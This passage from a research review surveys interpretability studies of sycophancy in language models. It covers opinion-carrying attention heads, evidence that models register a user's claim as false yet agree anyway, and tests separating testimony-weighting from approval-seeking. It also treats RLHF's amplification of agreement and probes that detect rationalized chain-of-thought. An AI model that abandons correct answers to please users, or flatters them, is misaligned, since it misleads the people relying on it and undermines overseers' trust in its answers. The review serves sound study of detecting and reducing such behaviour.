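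Gupta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four kinds of misleading cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example in the prompt that gives the same question a wrong label. In each of three models, eight heads accounted for 69% to 92% of the answers the cues changed. If an irrelevant fact works through the same heads as a user's opinion, the involvement of these heads alone is poor evidence that the model is trying to please the user.

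After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained a cue, base Llama followed cues in chat format about as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. In two public training pipelines, the final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues caution that their circuit plays only a modest role in free-form answers. Chen and colleagues found the same opinion heads at work on free-form trivia, but they measured only the first token of each answer.

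### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

A user can also express doubt without proposing an alternative. Chen and colleagues let Llama answer correctly and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most influential early attention heads were the same as when the user named an answer.

Several of the other heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user objected. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, allowing the model to choose another option. This fits the patching results, but the model's first reply also contains the correct answer, so the heads may encode a copy of that text rather than a new judgement about the question. The evidence for this pattern also comes from two models, because Gemma changed its answer on only 12 questions when the user only expressed doubt.

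Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of doubt in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes to predict when a model would abandon a correct answer, then pushed activations away from the direction the probes identified. Pushing on a few middle-layer heads worked best, cutting the share of correct answers the models abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Pushing activations along a random direction in the same kind of component lowered Llama's rate to 42.7%, so about a third of Llama's improvement may be unrelated to sycophancy.

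These heads attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's apology. Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a "truthful" direction from earlier research. Its answers became more accurate both before and after the user's challenge, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as it did without steering. Giving a correct answer and keeping it when challenged therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms.

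### A single layer

*Belief Without Justification* (Noël, ICML 2026) locates sycophancy in a different component. In ten of eleven instruction-tuned models, Noël could control it through one weight matrix in the feed-forward part of a single layer. Weakening the matrix's dominant direction reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it made the models more sycophantic even on neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral-7B, and Noël had predicted from its weights that the edit would fail.

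This need not conflict with the results on attention heads. Heads could carry the opinion to the final token, and a feed-forward layer could then process it, in which case editing either would change the answer. A successful edit shows that behaviour depends on a component, but not that the opinion enters there.

### Biased retrieval or override

In an override, the network would retrieve helium (D) and then answer hydrogen (B). The logit lens might show this at the final token of the deceptive run, with (D) gaining probability in some layer before (B) overtakes it. In biased retrieval, the retrieval heads fetch (B) from the start, so (D) never becomes more probable than (B).

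Llama's behaviour on these questions looks like biased retrieval. Llama reads the user's opinion before it has formed any answer, its retrieval heads then encode the user's option, and Wang and colleagues saw no strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. Their curves fit this account better than the override their title describes.

Joswin and colleagues interpret their medical results as erasure, in which a late layer overwrites the correct answer. Erasure would require the correct answer to be present at the final token before that layer, in the same run that contains the misleading hint. If it is present there only in runs without the hint, the network may have failed to retrieve it when the hint was given. The lens misses information that isn't yet in the form of an output token, so a test would also need probes that can read the answer in earlier layers.

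A network can still hold the correct answer when retrieval at the final token is biased. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models short passages arguing for a wrong option. In Llama-3, the passages acted mainly through one attention head in layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring only the head's original attention raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points on average, compared with 47 points for restoring its whole output. The head could therefore still copy the correct option, but the passages had shifted its attention elsewhere.

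Sun and colleagues also trained probes on the option tokens that this head reads, and the probes could still tell the correct option from the one the passage promoted. The probes may have just detected which option the passage mentioned, so this is weak evidence that the network still represented the other option as correct. An internal signal that the user's claim is wrong would be more direct evidence, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports finding one in a small set of attention heads.

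## Whether the network still marks the user's claim as false

When a model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have missed the error, or registered it and agreed anyway. Pandey calls these "blind agreement" and "registered-but-overridden". Under blind agreement, developers would have to teach the model to tell right claims from wrong ones. If the network already registers the error, a monitor could look for that signal, and training would only need to change how the model uses it.

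### Ranking the heads

Pandey tested twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions. In the sycophancy prompts, a user writes "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?", and the answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In the judging prompts, nobody states a belief, and the model has to say whether a statement is true. The two sets use different questions, so shared facts can't explain a similarity between them.

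For each attention head, Pandey averaged what the head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, separately for wrong and right answers, and took the length of the difference:

importance = ‖ mean output (wrong answer) − mean output (right answer) ‖

Suppose a head's output is just two numbers. If it averages (3, 1) after wrong answers and (0, −3) after right ones, the difference is (3, 4) and the head's importance is 5. A head with the same average output in both cases has an importance of 0.

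Pandey then compared each model's top heads on the two tasks, listing as many for each task as the square root of the model's total number of heads. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list has 15, and two random lists would share about one (15 × 15 / 208). The real lists shared 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

Heads that do general work would appear on the lists for many tasks, so Pandey replaced the judging task in Gemma-2-2B with other factual tasks. The overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads when the new task still required judging correctness and fell to 5 of 15 when it didn't. Most of the overlap in this model therefore seems to depend on judging correctness.

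A head's output can differ greatly after right and wrong answers without affecting the reply. To test for an effect, Pandey ranked the heads of three smaller models by activation patching. The top 15 heads for the two tasks had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They had only 3 in common in Llama-3.1-8B, although the first method had found 21 of 32 shared there. Chen and colleagues also traced the opinion heads mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

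The causal evidence is stronger in Gemma-2-2B and Microsoft's Phi-4. Pandey used path patching, which replaces the signal on a single connection between two components. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on one task had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on the other, and the figures for Phi-4 were similar.

### Silencing the shared heads

Pandey next set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. The model's agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging plain statements went from 69% to 70%.

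This favours the second account. A model that agrees blindly treats right and wrong claims alike, so removing heads should not make it accept many more wrong ones. The shared heads must therefore have carried something that counted against agreeing. The model kept its knowledge without them, since it judged plain statements as well as before. With the heads silenced, it accepted most wrong claims, although it could still judge many such claims when nobody endorsed them.

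The result doesn't show what happened in the 28% of cases where the intact model accepted the wrong claim. The heads may have registered those errors too, but something else may have overridden their signal, or the signal may have been missing on just those questions. Pandey's importance score can't distinguish these possibilities because it averages over all the wrong claims, including those the model rejected.

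Qwen3-8B is more informative here because it agreed with every wrong claim in the test set. Its lists still shared 25 of 34 heads. Pandey also trained a probe to tell the model's activations after wrong claims from those after right ones, and this probe classified plain true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.85. The activations therefore still contained information about which claims were wrong, as the second account predicts.

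Silencing the shared heads raised agreement with the user in Gemma but lowered it by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, so the same kind of head seems to reduce agreement in one model and increase it in the other. Qwen's accuracy on plain statements was 50% both before and after. A model that always gave the same verdict would also score 50% on a balanced set, so this result can't show that Qwen's knowledge survived.

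The largest models are harder to test this way. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages changed agreement by 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −10 to +17). Pandey attributes this to other components taking over when so few heads are missing. But deleting the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream raised agreement with wrong claims from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B.

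### A sign of falsehood or a "no" in preparation

Pandey checked which words the shared direction favours when the network converts it into output, to see what the direction encodes. In Gemma, one end favoured words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other favoured "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Pandey describes this as an axis from rejection to endorsement.

The signal may instead reflect the reply the model was about to give. Gemma-2-2B rejected most wrong claims, so a signal for its reply would also separate wrong claims from right ones. The same problem arises in Jayabahu's game, where truth and the expected answer coincide. Removing a signal for "no" would make the model agree more often without changing any representation of falsehood. The steady accuracy on plain statements counts against this reading, because the model has to give a verdict there too, though in different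 words. The Qwen3-8B result also counts against it, because that model always replied yes and a signal for its reply would not separate wrong claims from right ones.

Two tasks can also rely on the same heads without those heads writing the same signal. Pandey ran a third task with contested claims that have no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". Many of the same heads ranked high in five models, but the direction they wrote was almost perpendicular to the factual one, with absolute cosines below 0.14. For sycophancy and judging, the average cosine across each model's top 20 heads was between 0.43 and 0.81 in six models. Gemma-2-2B, the model in the main silencing test, had the highest average. In each of the other five, the lowest of the 20 cosines was negative, between −0.03 and −0.27, so at least one head wrote in nearly unrelated directions on the two tasks.

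### Training that changes agreement

If sycophancy overrides an error signal, training could reduce the sycophancy without changing the signal. To examine this, Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same base weights with different post-training. Pandey also trained two models with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a preferred reply more probable and a rejected one less so. The 1,000 training pairs favoured replies that corrected a mistaken user. In half of the prompts the user was right and the preferred reply agreed, so the model couldn't succeed by always objecting.

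| Comparison | Agreement with wrong claims | Sign of the shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B | 39% to 3.5% | shared heads: 57 of 72 to 51 of 72 |
| Mistral-7B, before and after training | 28% to 2% | probe transfer: 0.844 to 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B, before and after training | 52% to 28% | probe transfer: 0.674 to 0.648 |

Probe transfer here is the AUROC of a probe trained on the sycophancy prompts and tested on plain statements. Pandey decided in advance to count a change of less than 0.05 as no change. In a control with randomly swapped preferences, the AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

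The experiment gives another reason to doubt that the models agree blindly. Pandey measured the drop on questions outside the training set, so training can't have taught the models the answers. If they still agreed with users who were right, they must already have had some information that distinguished true claims from false ones.

The persistence of the signal is less striking, because the training was light. It changed only a small part of the attention weights, and knowledge of trivia would be expected to survive it. Gemma's probe also transferred only modestly before the training. Zephyr-7B, made from Mistral-7B by preference training, tests the override account more directly because its sycophancy rose. It agreed with wrong claims 3.6 times as often as Mistral-7B, while the similarity between its two head rankings barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.848, against 0.846).

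Pandey also argues that the Llama refresh hid the mechanism without removing it, because deleting the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one. But the newer model started from a lower baseline. Adding those increases to the baselines gives about 50% for the older model and about 31% for the newer one, so the newer model still agreed less after the deletion than the older one did before it.

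### How to establish that a model knew the answer

A model that never knew the answer can't override it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, set an explicit test for this. They put each question to the model without any user opinion and kept it only if it met four conditions:

- *Margin*: the correct answer is at least e, or about 2.7, times as probable as the next best one.
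- *Entropy*: the uncertainty over all candidate answers is at most 1.5 nats, where 0 means certainty.
- *Stability*: the margin holds under every paraphrase of the question.
- *Sampling*: the model gives the correct answer in at least 80% of 50 random draws.

The last condition is the strictest. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and two wrong ones 20% each. The margin is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, above the required 1.0, and the entropy is 0.95 nats. The question meets both the margin and entropy conditions, but the model would answer correctly in only about 60% of draws. The entropy limit alone would admit a model guessing evenly among four options, whose entropy is 1.39 nats.

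For questions that passed, Vennemeyer and colleagues separated three behaviours. In *sycophantic agreement*, a user says "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and the model answers 5. In *genuine agreement*, the user says 6 and the model answers 6. *Sycophantic praise* is flattery such as "You are brilliant", whatever the answer. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour from activations at the end of the model's reply, using arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts.

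In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. Activations in those layers distinguished agreement from disagreement, but not whether the user was right. By layer 25 the cosine had dropped to about 0.07, and between layers 20 and 30 the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

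Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction to the activations made the model accept wrong claims more often and barely changed how often it agreed with correct ones. The effect was much smaller on 2,451 harder questions built around popular misconceptions. The model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering, and steering changed that by at most 4.5 points. Agreement with correct users changed by 0.2 points or less.

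Sycophantic and genuine agreement look the same in a transcript, so their separation inside the network suggests that it represents the false reply differently. But on the questions that passed the strict test of knowledge, the unsteered model gave in to almost no wrong claims, so the sycophantic replies used to find the directions can't have been mostly its own lapses. They were largely prepared sentences, which differed from the genuine ones in being false. Marks and Tegmark had already found that networks separate plain true and false sentences in their middle layers. The experiment extends that finding to false sentences that echo a user, but it doesn't show that a model marks its own reply as false when it gives in.

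### Probes that miss the model's own lapses

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on plain statements and tested them on replies in which the model had switched to the user's answer. The probes did little better than chance. If the network marked those replies as false in the way it marks ordinary falsehoods, the probes should have detected them.

Pandey explains the conflicting results by the type of probe used. Pandey argues that a probe fitted to the full residual stream learns features specific to its training task as well as features the tasks share, so probes trained on different tasks are nearly perpendicular (a cosine of about 0.1) and transfer badly. A difference of means keeps only the shared features, and Pandey cites an AUROC of 0.83 for transfer in Gemma-2-2B.

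This explanation fits poorly with Pandey's own methods. According to the appendix, the probe that scored 0.83 was a logistic regression on the full residual stream, the kind of probe that, on this explanation, causes the failure. Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes predicts transfer only moderately well, so a cosine of 0.1 is weak evidence about why transfer failed. And Pandey's smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached only 0.61, about what Ying and colleagues found in chat models.

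The two experiments differ in more basic ways, which seem a likelier cause:

| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the probe reads | last token of the user's prompt | the model's reply |
| What it has to separate | users who are wrong from users who are right | replies the model changed from replies it kept |
| Task | check a trivia claim | choose a lettered exam option |
| Direction of transfer | sycophancy prompts to plain statements | mainly plain statements to sycophantic replies |

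Both results could therefore be correct. After "I believe the capital is Sydney. Am I correct?", the vector at the question mark might indicate that the claim is false, while the vectors for the model's reply, "Yes, it's Sydney," might not.

### Truth heads and opinion heads

Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, that Pandey's shared heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. Pandey found these heads by comparing prompts where the user was wrong with prompts where the user was right. All of these prompts contain an opinion, so the comparison cancels out whatever a head does with opinions in general. Chen and colleagues instead compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picked out the opinion heads.

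The objection doesn't undermine Pandey's central claim, because the second account requires a head that reflects truthfulness during a sycophantic exchange. It does weaken the further claim that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. That claim was already doubtful, because the silencing results showed that the heads in Gemma-2-2B worked against agreement.

The conflict over the correct answer is harder to resolve. Chen and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions looked like biased retrieval, not like a network detecting an error and overriding it. The difference may come from the question. Answering "Am I correct?" calls for checking a claim, whereas choosing a letter calls for finding an answer, so a network could mark the user's claim as false in the first case and never check it in the second. However, Chen and colleagues probed for which option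 a head encoded, and that could miss a signal that the user's option is wrong if the signal doesn't also identify the right one.

Genadi and colleagues found little overlap between their sycophancy direction and earlier "truthful" directions, which also seems to be evidence against a shared signal. Pandey attributes the low overlap to differences in prompt format and says that the shared-head study avoided them by using identical templates. But the templates were identical only within each task, because one task asks "Am I correct?" and the other asks for true or false. Genadi and colleagues also studied users who expressed doubt without making a claim that the network could mark as false, so the two studies may not be measuring the same thing.

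Pandey and Chen and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt, while Ying and Vennemeyer and their colleagues read them in the reply. A study could read both places in the same conversations, using only those where the model gives in on a question it demonstrably knows. This would show whether the network marks the user's claim as false at the end of the prompt and whether it still does so during the reply. The probe would need to be trained on wrong claims that have the same format but that no user had endorsed. Qwen3-8B would be a good first model to test, since it gave in every time.

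## Whether models treat a user's opinion as evidence or seek approval

When a model stops saying that Australia's capital is Canberra because a user believes it is Sydney, there could be two explanations. The model may over-weight testimony, treating the user's remark as stronger evidence than it is, or it may seek approval, giving the answer the user would like whatever the evidence. Both faults produce the same transcript, but they need different remedies. A model that over-weights testimony would also follow a mistaken web page, and would have to judge sources better. A model that seeks approval might answer correctly if the user couldn't see the reply. The distinction also matters for motivated belief, since a person can be misled by a bad witness without wanting the claim to be true.

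Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a user's opinion should move a model's answer. Suppose a model is choosing between Sydney and Canberra as Australia's capital and gives Sydney a probability of 5%. A user who is right 80% of the time on such questions then says Sydney. The user's opinion multiplies the odds for Sydney by 80/20, or 4, which raises them from 5 to 95 to 20 to 95. Sydney's probability is now 17%, so the model should still answer Canberra. Only a user who is right more than 95% of the time should change the model's answer.

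Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy about facts happens largely because models give too much weight to a user's opinion. They use "in-context updating" to mean a model revising its answers based on information supplied during a conversation. Much of this updating is useful, as when a reference work corrects a wrong answer. They judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right, since good evidence can point to a false answer and an unsupported guess can be correct.

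### The same claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested four commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, choosing the one that Llama 3.3 70B rated most plausible. They attributed the endorsement to:

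- the user ("I believe the answer is...")
- a third party without credentials, such as a friend of the user
- an expert, such as a professor who teaches the subject
- a reference work, such as a standard textbook
- several independent sources that agree
- a lookup tool that the model itself calls

Every kind of source changed some answers, but the credible sources changed them far more often than the user did. In a separate experiment, the prompt gave a source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, and the models adopted the source's answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. A user who merely reported a lookup tool's result influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself did.

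The researchers also tested prompts in which the user and another source each endorsed a different wrong answer. They swapped which source gave which answer, and the order of the statements, so that neither the answers themselves nor their order could explain the result. When the models changed their answers, they sided more often with the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin. Approval-seeking alone would not readily explain a preference for a professor's answer over the user's own.

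These results show that the models respond to how good the evidence looks, but not that they respond by the right amount. The models had answered all of these questions correctly before anyone made a claim.

### Changing who reads the answer

A user is both a source of claims and the audience for the reply. To separate these roles, Shapira and colleagues kept the user's false claim in the prompt and varied whether the answer would be seen by the user, who could respond, or only by an independent grader. In both conditions, they told the model that the score depended only on factual correctness.

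The user's claim moved the models toward the wrong answer by a similar amount in both audience conditions. Models that ignored the instructions about the audience would produce the same result, so the researchers also asked the models who would receive the reply and gave them a side task with two choices, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, the better choice depended on the audience: RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. In other versions, SAFE was better for either audience, to detect models that chose RELAY whenever the user was watching. The researchers report that the models understood the audience condition and used it when it was relevant.

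The test is good evidence that these models don't adjust factual answers according to who is watching. It is weaker evidence against approval-seeking in general, because even the prompt with a visible user removed any reward for pleasing that user. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not phrase their answers tactfully.

Whom a model is addressing may matter more when a question has no exam-style answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgements of users' posts and opinions with their direct replies to those users. The replies shifted toward agreement or toward taking no stance. Replying to someone is a different task from evaluating a text, so the shift could reflect ordinary politeness as well as approval-seeking. Still, the result on exam questions may not extend to advice or moral judgements.

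### Less sycophantic models also accept fewer corrections

If a user's claim and a textbook's claim affect a model through the same process, a model that resists one should tend to resist the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this with a set of questions, half of which the model had answered correctly and half wrongly. They paired each question in the first half with a claim for a wrong answer, and each question in the second half with a claim for the correct answer.

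| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also accepted far fewer claims from sources that deserved more weight. Its acceptance rates for the two kinds of source differ by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, so it seems to resist claims in general rather than judge which sources to trust. Each rate averages over helpful and harmful claims, so a high rate isn't bad in itself, and Sonnet 5's 78% is not the share of correct answers it abandoned.

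The correlation between models could simply reflect confidence, since a model that is surer of its first answer will be harder for anyone to sway. The researchers therefore also compared each model with and without simple remedies for sycophancy, which were system prompts warning against undue agreement with the user and, for two open models, steering along a sycophancy direction. The remedies lowered deference to both users and credible sources, and the correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

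On one set of questions, user pressure changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers 57.4% of the time. A system prompt telling the model to avoid being overly agreeable cut that rate to 21.8%, but the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 57.0% to 35.9%.

### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues next looked for the individual weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 replies per model in which it had given up a correct answer, either because the user suggested a wrong one or because the user expressed doubt. For each weight w they estimated what would happen to these replies if they set it to zero:

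pruning score = average of −w × (∂ℓ/∂w)

The loss ℓ is higher when the reply is less probable, and ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w increases. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the score, −w · ∂ℓ/∂w, estimates the resulting change in loss. If w is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, the score is +0.1, and removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply about 10% less probable.

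Weights that support sycophancy may also support other tasks, so the researchers computed a similar score on neutral questions and general instructions and excluded the weights that mattered most there. They then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest sycophancy scores to zero, about one in ten million. None of the examples they used to choose the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

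On new questions with the same wordings, user pressure changed 37.5% of Llama's answers after pruning, down from 57.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices left the rate at 57.4%. Llama's accuracy on MMLU barely changed, while Qwen's fell from 67.9% to 64.3%. Both models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so pruning had not removed their general ability to use context.

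The researchers then measured how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it endorsed, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)):

| Model | Endorsed answer | Claim from the user, before and after pruning | Claim from a reliable source, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | wrong | 5.59 to 3.63 | 6.49 to 3.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | correct | 5.91 to 2.95 | 6.14 to 2.86 |
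| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong | 16.37 to 9.42 | 24.97 to 15.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | correct | 19.06 to 13.29 | 24.86 to 18.72 |

A shift of 5.59 raises an answer's probability from 1% to 73%, while a shift of 3.63 raises it only to 28%. Pruning therefore considerably reduced the influence of the user's false claims, as intended, but it also reduced the influence of correct claims from reliable sources. In Llama, useful corrections from reliable sources lost 53% of their influence and the user's false claims lost 35%. In Qwen, the corrections lost 25% and the false claims lost 42%, which suggests that the two effects are partly separable there.

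Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the new weights, 38.8% were on the original list in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, the overlaps were 84.7% and 69.9%. Weights chosen for recalling trivia overlapped with the sycophancy weights by 1% or less.

The overlap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the model defers for the same reason in both sets of examples. In both, someone names or doubts an option and the model changes its answer accordingly. Weights that carry a named option to the answer would be on both lists whether the model deferred out of trust or to please. Similarly, the attention heads that pass on a user's opinion also pass on other misleading cues. Also, more than 60% of the weights on each list were not on the other.

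Pruning had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise of a user's work or validation of the user's moral views. The positive share of Llama's feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems averaged 49.4% before pruning and 49.9% after. Such flattery may have a different cause, possibly approval-seeking.

### Separate directions for sources and users

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found more separation between users and other sources. They compared the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" with a user who says "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]", where X is the same wrong answer. The verified-source note changed 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. For each cue they computed a difference-of-means direction from the activations with and without it, and then deleted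 one direction at a time. The table gives the change in how often each model followed the wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Deleted direction | Wrong answer from the source | Wrong answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
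| OLMo-3.1-32B | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, deleting a direction mainly affected deference to the cue it came from. The separation was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where deleting the source direction reduced deference to the user slightly more than deleting the user direction did. In OLMo-2, deleting a control direction for the assistant persona reduced deference to the source just as much, so Kumar and Chopra exclude that model from their claim.

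The cosines between the source and user directions were 0.90 to 0.99, so the directions were almost parallel despite their different effects. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both contain a large shared signal that someone has endorsed an answer and a small signal for who endorsed it, though they haven't isolated the shared part. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They computed a direction from source endorsements on trivia and added it to GPT-OSS during long arguments with a user, which raised the share of dialogues in which the model gave in from 39% to 91%.

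Even a model that weighed testimony perfectly would have to represent who was speaking, so separate signals for users and sources don't imply approval-seeking. They are more relevant to the remedy, because if developers can reduce deference to users with little effect on deference to sources, the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found is avoidable. However, Kumar and Chopra measured only how often the models followed wrong answers, not whether the models could still use correct information after the deletion.

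### The extra weight of the user's word

Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This doesn't fit neatly with the view that models treat a user's opinion only as evidence. The gap resembles the one Wang and colleagues found between "I believe" and "they believe".

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, built a measure around this difference. They asked models for the probability of an outcome in tasks without a clear answer, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They then added a belief in that outcome, attributed either to a named third party or to the user. The third party's effect served as an estimate of how much the opinion counts as evidence, and any further shift was the user's extra pull. These are the shifts in log-odds:

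| Model | Shift from the third party's belief | Further shift when the belief is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user's opinion had a statistically significantly larger effect than a third party's in every model, but the size of the difference varied widely. Starting from 50%, this extra effect would raise the probability to 65% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 52% in GPT-4o mini. In the two small Llama models, the third party's opinion had no effect in the expected direction, so nearly all of the shift depended on the opinion coming from the user.

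The extra influence of a user's own opinion may come from approval-seeking, but there are other explanations. A user who writes "I asked a friend, and they said B" hasn't endorsed B, and may be mentioning it because they doubt the friend, which would make the remark weaker evidence than "I believe the answer is B". Atwell and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that mentioning only one outside opinion hints at the user's own view. In that case, their control underestimates the user's influence.

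They also compared the models' probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives from each model's own stated estimates. A user's opinion usually increased the error when the model had moved too far in response to other evidence, and reduced it when the model had moved too little. So a model can end up closer to the rational answer because it gave the user too much weight.

### Approval sought only during training

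Models might also over-weight users because developers trained them for approval, even if no approval is at stake when they answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's preferences between replies and then scores the language model's output. In an idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward r:

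new probability ∝ original probability × e^(βr)

The constant β sets how strongly training favors reward. Suppose a model originally agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting the user. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for agreement and 0.8 for correction, so the model agrees 40% of the time after training. If it had originally agreed 1% of the time, training would raise that to only 2.7%. Training therefore has the most effect where the model was already unsure.

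Researchers tested whether public reward models favour agreement by having them score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt in a set where the user had made a mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

This process doesn't require the finished model's behavior to depend on who is reading. The model could have a fixed habit of giving users too much weight, keep it in a conversation with a private grader, and so pass the audience test even though the habit came from human approval. Part of the habit may also predate post-training, since base Llama already has most of the opinion heads.

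Human raters may favour an agreeable reply because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's misconception and think the reply is correct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that if shared misconceptions contribute much to the bias toward agreement, it should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies than when someone else does.

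## Internal shifts toward a preferred answer during reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A misleading hint may push the model toward an answer while it processes the prompt, so that the reasoning only justifies a choice already made. Or the hint may gradually shift the reasoning until it leads to the wrong answer. Researchers can look for the difference in the activations at each token of the reasoning. They can also stop the model after any sentence, add words such as "the answer is", and measure the probability of each option at that point.

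### Predicting the outcome from the prompt

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, with and without a planted hint. They used three kinds of hint:

- *Sycophancy*: the prompt says that an expert indicates the answer is A.
- *Consistency*: the prompt shows the model having already answered A, and asks it to explain its reasoning.
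- *Metadata*: a tag in the prompt marks A as the correct choice.

They sorted the responses by comparing the answers with and without the hint:

| Answer without the hint | Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | motivated |
| A | B | A | resistant |
| A | A | A | aligned |

This definition of motivated reasoning depends only on whether the hint changed the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one, so a model that corrects a mistake on an expert's advice also counts as motivated. Kunda's definition for people, unlike this one, requires a wish or preference about the outcome.

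When a model gives the hinted answer, it is hard to tell whether it would have done so without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared two detectors on such cases. The first was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the prompt, reasoning and answer and rated from 0 to 1 how likely it was that the hint had caused the model to give that answer. The second was a probe on the residual stream, trained in one version on activations from just before the reasoning and in another on activations from its end. For the expert and metadata hints, they dropped every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so neither detector could rely on an open admission.

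The probe is non-linear. It scores a new activation x by its similarity to each training activation x′:

similarity = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. After each round of training, the method gives more weight in M to the directions along which the predictions change most. It repeats this ten times.

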